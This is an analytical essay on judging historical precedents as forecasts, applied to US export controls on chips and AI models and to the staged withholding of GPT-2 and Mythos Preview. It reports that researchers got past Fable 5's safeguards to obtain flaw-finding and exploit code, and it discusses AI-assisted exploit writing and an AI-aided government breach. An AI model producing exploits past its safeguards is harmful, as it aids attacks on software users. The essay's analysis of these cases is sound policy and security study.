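Researchers could apply the six questions to open debates. They would collect every precedent argument in a fixed set of documents, such as a year of legislative hearings on technology, so that nobody could pick only the memorable ones. One person would write a resolution criterion for each forecast, and another would calculate the base rate. Several raters would then answer the questions without knowing who made the argument or how the other raters answered. The researchers would use a fixed rule to convert the answers into probabilities and publish them before any of the forecasts' deadlines.

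The criteria would fail if raters often gave different answers to the same question. They would also fail if the resulting forecasts had no better Brier scores than forecasts that used the base rate alone or gave every precedent the same small weight. If well-rated precedents predicted correctly 55% of the time and badly rated ones 35%, a study would need about 95 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The precedents would have to come from many separate debates, because arguments within the same debate tend to succeed or fail together.

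Waiting for outcomes would take years, so researchers could instead use obscure old disputes, disguised as in Green and Armstrong's study, or newly released files, as in a retrodiction tournament. They could also teach the questions to a randomly chosen half of a group of forecasters and compare the two halves, much as Chang and colleagues did with their short training course.

Language models could do much of the rating. Karvetski et al. (2026) had models score more than 55,000 explanations of forecasts for sixty patterns of reasoning. In a preregistered analysis, the scores predicted accuracy better than older methods of text analysis did. Models would be less suitable for rating famous old disputes, since their training data probably includes the outcomes.

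People who already use history to plan for new technology have asked for this kind of evidence. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes a one-day workshop in which 12 business leaders, former members of Congress and other participants discussed the future of AI using three historical case studies. The organizers thought the history had made the discussion more realistic. But every participant received the case studies, so there was no comparison group, and the organizers recommended designing future workshops to measure whether history helps.

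## Precedents used for and against export controls on AI

An export control requires anyone selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad to get a government licence first. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep the most advanced AI chips, and much of the machinery for making them, out of China. It also applied them to two AI models for eighteen days in June 2026. Supporters and opponents of these controls both argue from precedent, and most of their precedents are old enough that we can check how they turned out.

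### Lewis's six failures and one success

James Lewis, who works on technology policy at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, gives one of the fullest arguments against chip controls. In an article for CEPA, he forecasts that they will probably produce a stronger Chinese AI and chip industry. He supports this with six precedents:

- **Machine tools.** In the 1980s the Soviet Union used imported machine tools to make quieter submarine propellers. The United States tightened its controls, which by Lewis's account drove American toolmakers out of business.
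- **Satellites.** In the late 1990s the United States stopped China from launching American-made satellites. European manufacturers developed their own parts to replace American ones, and China went on building its Long March rockets.
- **Encryption.** Foreign software companies were displacing American ones until the United States lifted its export limits in 1999.
- **Computers.** American officials tried for decades to keep China two generations behind in processors. Chips improved faster than officials could update the limits, buyers combined weaker chips, and China invested more in its own industry.
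- **Imagery satellites.** Officials approved so few sales that foreign companies took the market with small satellites of their own.
- **Drones.** The United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, which then developed the Bayraktar.

Lewis also concedes that a few controls succeeded, such as those on designs for military jet-engine parts, which covered the know-how for making the parts as much as the parts themselves. He accepts that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but not, in his view, by enough to outweigh the damage to American industry.

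Lewis chose the six cases because the controls failed. In *H200*, a version of the article on his own website, he introduces them as "salient examples of export control failures". Someone who searches for failures will find some even if most controls work, so the list shows that controls can fail but gives almost no information about how often.

Lewis first used the list against the AI diffusion rule, the Biden administration's plan for controlling AI exports worldwide. He republished it during the debate over letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, so nobody can check Lewis's forecast about the rule.

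The six cases also had different outcomes. Some support the claim that American companies lost business, and fewer support the claim that a country became strong in a technology it was denied.

| Precedent | Did American companies lose business? | Did the denied country build a strong industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Yes, by Lewis's account | He does not say that the Soviet Union did |
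| Satellites | Yes, at least for some years | Partly, in China |
| Encryption | In some markets | The controls covered most of the world, so no single country was denied |
| Computers | He does not say so | Yes, in China, over decades |
| Imagery satellites | Yes | He names no denied country |
| Drones | Yes | Yes, in Turkey |

The forecast about China concerns the last column, where only computers and drones clearly support it.

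Some of the facts are also open to challenge. The propeller tools came from Toshiba Machine in Japan, with control equipment from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Both sales broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies agreed what to keep from communist countries. The tools sold for about $17 million, and a widely quoted estimate put the cost to the American navy at $30 billion. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, uses those two sums to illustrate the paradox of denying technology to rivals, though The Foreign Service Journal (2025) calls the real damage unclear. If the sale did serious harm, the case supports enforcing controls at least as well as it supports dropping them. Japanese competitors were also taking over the American toolmakers' home market well before the scandal broke in 1987.

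Lewis says refusing to sell drones created competitors in Turkey, Israel and China. But Israel was already building drones in the 1970s, and the US Navy bought an Israeli design in the 1980s. China's chip industry grew to third place in the world while its factories bought most of their machinery from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

### Satellites

Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with missiles, and for most of the period since 1976 the United States has regulated commercial satellites as weapons. The State Department's arms-export rules, known as ITAR, applied to them until 1996, when the government moved them to the Commerce Department's looser list. After two Chinese rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites, the manufacturers helped to investigate. Members of Congress feared that this had helped China's missile programme, and a 1998 law put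 satellites back under ITAR from 1999. They stayed there until 2014.

A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory put American manufacturers' share of the world satellite market at 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space Review, gives a fall from 83% to 50%. The essay counts only commercial communications satellites, a market that American companies had dominated, while the study covers all satellite manufacturing. The two sources also average different years. The proportional falls are similar, about 35% in the study and 40% in the essay.

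The essay's author blamed the controls for a significant part of the fall. The French company Alcatel advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, and its share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. The Arab operator Arabsat ordered from a European manufacturer instead of Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared licensing delays. But the author said that a slump in telecommunications had also cut orders, and that governments often owned part of the operators and bought satellites for foreign policy reasons.

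Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that controls were not the main cause. He gives five reasons:

- The studies mostly stopped at 2008 or earlier. American market share was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR.
- Industry statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order. Much of the high share of 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered earlier in the decade, also under ITAR.
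- The fall coincided with the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession, which bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar.
- Hardly anyone was still selling ITAR-free satellites by 2014. The most profitable model had never been free of controlled parts, because American suppliers had failed to get licences for theirs.
- Europe and China had their own reasons to build satellites. China launched its first test satellite for a rival to GPS in 2000, too soon after the change for the controls to have caused it.

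The recovery is Hoffner's best evidence, because companies won the orders behind the 2013 figure well after 1999. But as Hoffner admits, the American share might have been higher still without the controls. Companies that answered the Air Force survey reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to licensing problems between 2003 and 2006, about 17% of foreign sales but only 1% of the industry's revenue. Even though these companies wanted looser rules, the losses they reported are much smaller than the fall in market share would suggest.

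The essay in The Space Review also predicted that American leadership in satellite manufacturing would disappear within a generation, in large part because of export controls. Seven years later, the American share was higher than in the Air Force study's starting period. People who still cite satellites as a lost market are usually relying on figures from the worst years.

Hoffner's paper deals less with whether the controls made China stronger. According to The Space Review, Chinese operators bought no satellites covered by American rules after 1999 and ordered more than six from European and Israeli companies. China also committed to its own satellite design, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. This part of the precedent supports Lewis's argument, though China's navigation satellites show it was investing in space anyway.

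### Encryption

Armies and spies had been almost the only users of encryption, so the United States classed encryption products as munitions until 1996. The rules covered software and source code as well as machines. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code.

The limits on encryption exports depended on the length of the key. A 1992 deal made it easier to export products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could crack in about a month at the time (Diffie and Landau, 2000, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work as a 40-bit one. Many companies sold a weak version abroad and a strong one at home, while others found it cheaper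 to sell the weak one everywhere.

Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, describe how the controls ended:

1. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. The administration still wanted companies to arrange for a third party to hold copies of the keys, so that police could get them.
2. In September 1998 it allowed exports of 56-bit products without a licence and without those arrangements.
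3. In September 1999 it announced the end of nearly all limits on retail products, whatever the length of the key.
4. In January 2000 the new rules took effect.

The government still required companies to submit products for review before selling them abroad, and it could still examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

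By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax export controls on encryption, and companies, privacy groups and lawsuits were also pressing for change. The controls were becoming harder to justify because foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 foreign countries, 22% more than seventeen months earlier. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. An industry lobby group helped pay for the survey, which did not measure sales.

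The evidence is mixed on Lewis's claim that foreign companies were displacing American ones. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1996 government study which found that American software still dominated world markets. They also describe Brokat, a German company that won half the European market for internet-banking software after offering banks stronger encryption than American browsers could. An economic institute predicted in 1998 that the controls would cost $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but the government abandoned them the next year, so the prediction cannot be tested.

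Kehl and colleagues argue that events proved the opponents right. Online shopping and banking grew quickly after 2000, and strong encryption became a basic part of the internet. Because of the controls, some software still accepted weak export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers found two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could force browsers to fall back on them.

Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent the form of encryption used on the internet, and Susan Landau also opposed the controls, but they called export control "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption, both abroad and inside the United States. Few customers bought a product mainly for its security, so companies had little reason to develop a strong version that they could sell only at home. By this account, the controls delayed widespread encryption for two decades, as the intelligence agencies wanted. Kehl and colleagues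 count the same delay as a harm. People who cite the encryption controls as a failure should say whether they mean that the controls didn't stop the technology from spreading or that they worked but were unwise.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work, as it had done with an earlier model that April.

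On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its 30 June post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a government official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

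The department did not publish the letter. The letter's legal basis was probably the power to tell a company privately that an export needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Officials had often used this power to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic answered that less capable models could do the same. It later tested several, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all of them reproduced the code.

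On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune (2026) described. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

Anthropic also wrote in its post of 30 June that it had since trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to share information about attempts to defeat its safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result an uneasy truce.

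While the AI controls were in force, the digital-rights group EFF compared them with the controls on encryption that it had fought in court in the 1990s. It said those cases had helped establish that code is speech protected by the American constitution, and that limits on AI models raise the same concerns. This is a legal argument rather than a forecast, and it is less settled than EFF suggests. Kehl and colleagues describe the rulings in the three main encryption cases as mixed, and a judge dismissed Karn's claims in one of them.

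Anyone who used the encryption precedent to predict that the directive would collapse would have been right, but the two sets of controls ended for different reasons. The government relaxed the encryption controls after years of lobbying, when foreign products had made them look pointless. It lifted the 2026 controls after the company had changed its product and accepted closer supervision. Foreign availability was again part of the argument, since Kimi K2.7 could do what the Amazon researchers had reported, but the public statements do not show how much this influenced officials.

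A forecaster could also have used past letters of this kind as a reference class. Just Security notes that such letters often come before broader public restrictions, which would have suggested that the controls would grow, but the controls ended in eighteen days. Most of the letters concerned sales of hardware to particular Chinese customers, so they were a poor match for a ban on every foreign user of a popular product.

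### Controls that supporters cite

Supporters of controls also cite precedents, including the Cold War. A paper for the Jamestown Foundation (2023) says that American controls will not be enough by themselves and calls for a new CoCom to keep military technology from China. CoCom operated for more than four decades, until 1994, and included nearly all of America's main allies. AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports that there is little hard evidence on whether it worked. CIA analysts were consistently pessimistic, because allies often did not join American controls and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes inside its own bloc. A 1979 congressional study found wide agreement that Western technology had helped the Soviet military, but no agreement on how much.

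The groups that control nuclear and missile technology are more promising precedents. Supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Argentina gave up its Condor missile in the early 1990s under American pressure, after the regime had made parts harder to buy. In 1993 Russia, also under American pressure, withdrew from a deal to teach India how to make rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen. India developed its own and first flew one successfully in 2014. The controls delayed India's rocket programme by about twenty years, but they also led India to develop an engine it did not have to buy from another country.

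The choice between these readings usually depends on the purpose. A twenty-year delay is a success for a government that wants to keep a rival from having a technology during a particular decade, but a company that hoped to keep selling engines to India would call it a failure.

Among the present controls, those on chipmaking equipment most resemble these cases. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government has refused to license them for China since 2019. Each machine has around 100,000 parts and depends on suppliers and engineers who have worked together for years. Lewis argues that the jet-engine controls succeeded because they covered scarce know-how. That explanation also applies to chipmaking equipment, which may therefore belong with the success rather than with the six failures.

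### Copyable software and scarce hardware

The encryption controls covered something that people could copy at almost no cost. The mathematics was public, and in the 1990s MIT Press published the full source code of an encryption program in a typeface that computers could easily scan. A programmer in another country could type or scan in the code and run it.

Chips can't be copied the way encryption software can. A chip design can't be used without a factory, and the factory depends on equipment that a few companies make. Chip controls therefore have a means of working that controls on encryption software lacked, though smugglers can still move finished chips and buyers can rent them in other countries.

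The encryption precedent fits some AI models better than others. It fits well once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because anyone can then copy the model. Fable 5, however, ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled, so the company could switch it off for every user on the evening the directive arrived. No official could have done that to the foreign encryption products of 1999. But keeping a model on controlled computers does not stop developers abroad from training a similar one, though their ability to do so depends partly on the chips they can get.

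Thresholds for fast-improving products go out of date quickly, a problem that appeared in Lewis's computer precedent and has recurred with AI chips. In the 1990s officials set the limit by a measure of computing speed, and buyers got around it by combining slower machines. After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia designed slightly weaker AI chips for the Chinese market, and officials tightened the limits a year later.

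### How often export controls succeed

No study seems to give a success rate for export controls. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) reviews cases from the nuclear, space, defence and computing industries and concludes that success depends on several conditions that rarely occur together. According to the Foreign Service Journal, hardly anyone has evaluated the controls rigorously in 75 years. A review for the Hoover Institution suggests that short, specialized control lists can delay access to particular technologies, but that broad controls probably work less well.

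The nearest base rate is for economic sanctions in general. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues counted 115 episodes and judged 40 of them, about a third, at least partly successful. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape rechecked those 40 and accepted only five as successes, or 4% of all the episodes. The gap between the two rates mostly shows how much a success rate depends on the definition of success. Neither rate transfers easily to export controls, because most sanctions are meant to make a government change its policy, whereas export controls are meant to keep it from having something.

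*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the causal effect of a 2007 American rule that limited sales to China of goods with military uses. Officials planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 before the rule took effect. The researchers compared two groups of Chinese companies before and after 2007: those that had imported the controlled products and those that had imported only the dropped ones.

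The rule reduced imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% and from the whole world by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers did not make up for the loss. It also led the affected companies to raise their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their applications for related patents.

This is the best available test of the mechanism behind Lewis's forecast, and it partly supports him. But patent applications are a better measure of effort than of capability. Officials had also dropped the 18 categories for reasons such as weak military use, so companies that bought them may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked their results with other statistical methods. The increase was concentrated in private companies, which makes state orders a less likely explanation.

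The two effects oppose each other, so the date a forecast is for matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that controls halve the computing power available to a country but speed up its growth from 40% a year to 50%. The country would have less computing power than it would have had without controls for about ten years, and more after that. If growth rises to 60%, it catches up in about five years. Someone who says that controls slow China down and someone who says that they strengthen it could therefore both be right, for different periods.

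### China's chips and models since 2022

In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, a class of chip that the leading Taiwanese manufacturer had been selling since 2018. A Chinese factory had made the processor with older imported machines. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said in April 2024 that Chinese chips were "years behind" American ones and that the export controls were working. Critics saw the phone as proof that the controls were not working. Deciding between these views requires knowing how large the five-year gap would have been without controls.

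Chinese models have caught up faster than Chinese chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 that came close to OpenAI's o1, which had been previewed only four months earlier. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 of the weakened Nvidia chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, so the controls may have hindered the company even though R1 looks like a defeat for them.

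Kimi K2.7's success in Anthropic's June 2026 tests is weaker evidence than it seems. Haiku 4.5, a much smaller American model, reproduced the same code, so success at the task does not show that a model is strong. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that the disputed ability was common.

### What would settle the arguments

| Argument | In its favour | Against it | A result that would count as a test |
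|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls will strengthen China's industry (Lewis) | Liu and colleagues found that an earlier rule stimulated research | He chose the cases for their endings and gives no date | By the end of 2030, Chinese makers of controlled products have gained more on foreign rivals than makers of similar uncontrolled ones |
| Controls will cost American companies their market, as with satellites | Market share fell after 1999 | It recovered under the same rules | American companies' share of AI-chip sales outside China falls below half by the end of 2030 |
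| Controls on AI models will fail, as with encryption | People can copy published models freely | Companies can switch off models that they host | Within a year of any new restriction, foreigners can use an equally capable model from elsewhere |
| Allied controls on scarce equipment can hold, as with missile parts and jet engines | Few suppliers exist, and the know-how is hard to copy | Supporters also choose their cases, and India built its own engine | No Chinese factory sells chips made with a Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machine before 2031 |

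The first test matters most, because a strong Chinese chip industry in 2030 would not by itself prove Lewis right. In 2014, years before the present controls, China announced a national plan to build one. Comparing controlled products with similar uncontrolled ones, as Liu and colleagues did, would help separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the plan.

Policy may change before any of these dates. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Looser rules would reduce both the harm that one side predicts and the stimulus that the other predicts. Anyone who registers a forecast now should state which controls it assumes and what happens to the forecast if the government drops them.

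## Precedents used for and against withholding capable AI models

Two months before the US government stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models, the company chose to restrict one itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

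Critics recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2, which turned out to be fairly harmless. Anthropic's researchers instead compared Mythos Preview with fuzzers, tools that test a program by feeding it huge amounts of random input and watching for crashes.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in passable prose. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases allowed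 time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' reaction to the plan as largely negative. They thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 did not keep the technology scarce. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times as large. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show how easily an attacker could replicate the model.

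OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports what the company and its partners learned in the nine months before the full model came out. People surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know of every threat.

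OpenAI meant its handling of GPT-2 to set a precedent. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

### Two readings, turned into predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, treats GPT-2 as the first use of a routine he calls "scare, hype, release". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he points out that several people behind the 2019 announcement, including Clark and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, now work at Anthropic.

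OpenAI itself has moved towards the view that GPT-2 was a false alarm, writing in 2025 that it had treated the model with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, who took part in the 2019 decision, objected to this account. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage thought it was sound to release the model in steps and share the lessons of each, and said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for doing so.

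Looking back on the 2019 warnings in *Import AI 375* (2024), Clark writes that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly years later, with much better models and less severely than he had expected. He suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies than an open release would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also doubts that anyone could have controlled the technology for long. By his cautious estimate, training a model like GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later.

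Marcus and Brundage agree that GPT-2 did little harm. To see where their readings differ about Mythos Preview, each has to become a prediction with a criterion and a date:

- If GPT-2 was a false alarm and Mythos Preview is another, Anthropic should let the public use an equally capable model within a year. In the year after that, no attack should cause $1 billion of damage by relying on such a model for work the attackers could not otherwise have done.
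- If GPT-2 was a sound trial of caution, the time gained should be useful. Defenders should fix most of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found before anyone can get an equally capable model without restrictions.

The damage figure is arbitrary, but someone has to set it in advance, or the forecast will be as hard to score as warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Both predictions could also come true, since a danger that defenders have removed looks afterwards much like one that never existed.

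Correctly forecasting release deserves little credit, because Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had better safeguards.

### How dangerous was Mythos Preview?

In 2019 OpenAI had little evidence of harm to show, whereas Anthropic published test results, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Given known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had written a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, although the test left out some of the browser's usual protections. Mythos Preview had also found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Human experts checked 198 of its reports and agreed with its exact severity rating in 89% of them.

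The computer scientist Cal Newport was unimpressed, noting in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had made nearly the same claim for Opus 4.6, with "over 500" flaws instead of "thousands". Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose own video had warned about Mythos, asked in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* whether he had gone too far, and put the chance at 50/50. Few people in this debate gave a number, but Wiblin gave no criterion for deciding whether his was right.

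Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates two abilities that the debate had mixed together. Epoch combined about fifteen tests of exploit writing into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview and had launched without catastrophe, but part of that comparison used an earlier, weaker version of Anthropic's model.

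The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organizations recorded 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic's partners were spending much more on the search, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier tools.

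### The fuzzer precedent

Carlini and colleagues write that when fuzzers were first used at scale, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and "they did." Today fuzzers are a standard part of defence. Google's OSS-Fuzz, for example, runs them continuously on important open-source projects. The researchers expect the same of AI "eventually". They think attackers may have the advantage at first if companies release models carelessly, but that defenders will win in the long run because they can fix flaws before new code ships.

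Carlini and colleagues forecast that AI will help defenders "eventually" but do not say when, so no number of bad years could prove them wrong. The history of fuzzers suggests it could take a long time. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, started the first fuzzing project in 1988, and Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, 28 years later. The wait was shorter if counted from the first large-scale use of fuzzers, but Carlini and colleagues give no date for that either.

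They also state a base rate, that most security tools have helped defenders more than attackers, but they give no count, and nobody seems to have made one. A count would have to include both the fuzzers and Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing companies' defences that criminal gangs adopted widely.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that knowledge of software flaws tends to help defenders because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and it reaches many users automatically. Attackers would also probably have found the flaw anyway. In 2019 both OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security to argue about GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that these ideas might not apply, since fake text exploits people's trust, which a software update can't fix. Mythos Preview's targets are software, so the comparison with computer security is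 closer.

The fuzzer precedent is still incomplete, because a fuzzer reports a crash and a skilled person then has to work out whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could do both. The precedent therefore covers finding flaws, where Epoch AI was unsure how far the model had advanced, but not writing exploits, where Epoch AI found a clear jump. Writing exploits has some defensive value, though, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves maintainers from chasing false alarms.

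Decades of fuzzing had also missed many flaws. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

### What has happened since April

Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, only nine weeks after announcing the restriction. Its filters send most requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, attributed the timing to greater confidence in these safeguards. Marcus took the release as proof that the danger had been hype.

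What this case proves depends on the criterion. The public got the general abilities of a Mythos-class model, but Anthropic deliberately withheld the ones that had worried it. In October the company still limited those to security professionals who pass a check, with three tiers of access.

A good test of AI-assisted discovery came later that month. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget (December 2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Within five days of the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's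 decoy servers. No large-scale attacks were known at that point, according to SC Media UK (October 2026), in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

The case gives the fuzzer argument some support, because defenders found the flaws first. It also shows how little time defenders have after finding a flaw. Since the models came from other companies, Anthropic's restriction did not affect who could find the flaws.

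Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated the gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, had used a similar gap to forecast that Chinese models could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. But an average gap does not show that a particular model has caught up with Mythos Preview, and catching up may take longer because Mythos Preview was well above the trend.

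| Prediction | Precedent behind it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The public can use an equally capable model within a year | GPT-2 as a false alarm | Mostly true since June, but not for cybersecurity |
| No $1 billion attack depends on such a model in the year after release | GPT-2 as a false alarm | Open until June 2027 |
| Defenders fix most of the serious flaws before an unrestricted model is as capable | GPT-2 as a sound trial | Open; maintainers had fixed under 1% of the flaws in April |
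| AI helps defenders more than attackers | Fuzzers | No date, so nobody can score it |

### How quickly attackers use a known flaw

When developers publish a fix, they also reveal that the flaw exists, and attackers can then target systems that have not installed the fix. The time between disclosure and exploitation provides a base rate to compare with both precedents. IAPS reports that this delay averaged 2.3 years in 2018, 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The figures come from Zero Day Clock, a website that has matched 3,529 flaws with exploits.

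The real fall may be smaller. The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, a small minority of those developers disclose. If the site groups flaws by the year of disclosure, recent averages are also too low, because the slow exploits have not happened yet. Suppose attackers always exploit half of these flaws within a month and the other half after four years. Flaws from 2018 would show an average of about two years, and flaws from early 2026 would show less than a month, even though attackers had not changed their behaviour. IAPS also describes the end point once as a working exploit and once as confirmed exploitation, which can happen at very different times.

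Even so, IAPS reports that the number of exploits has also grown, so attackers have probably become faster. Most of the change came before Mythos Preview existed and while OSS-Fuzz was already running. The overlap with OSS-Fuzz counts against the idea that fuzzers had given defenders a lasting advantage, at least on this measure.

Defenders are often much slower than attackers. In a survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment, which IAPS cites, only 15% installed fixes monthly or more often, and in most sectors the usual interval was a quarter or longer. With quarterly updates, the average wait before a fix is installed is about six weeks, roughly twice the 23 days attackers took in 2025.

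### How good a guide is GPT-2?

GPT-2 is a poor guide to the size of the danger. OpenAI feared a harm that depended on many readers believing generated text, and nobody had yet seen that happen on a large scale. Anthropic's fear was about software, and tests had already measured the ability that caused it. Attackers had also begun to use weaker models. IAPS describes one person who reportedly used AI in early 2026 to break into nine Mexican government organizations and take hundreds of millions of citizens' records.

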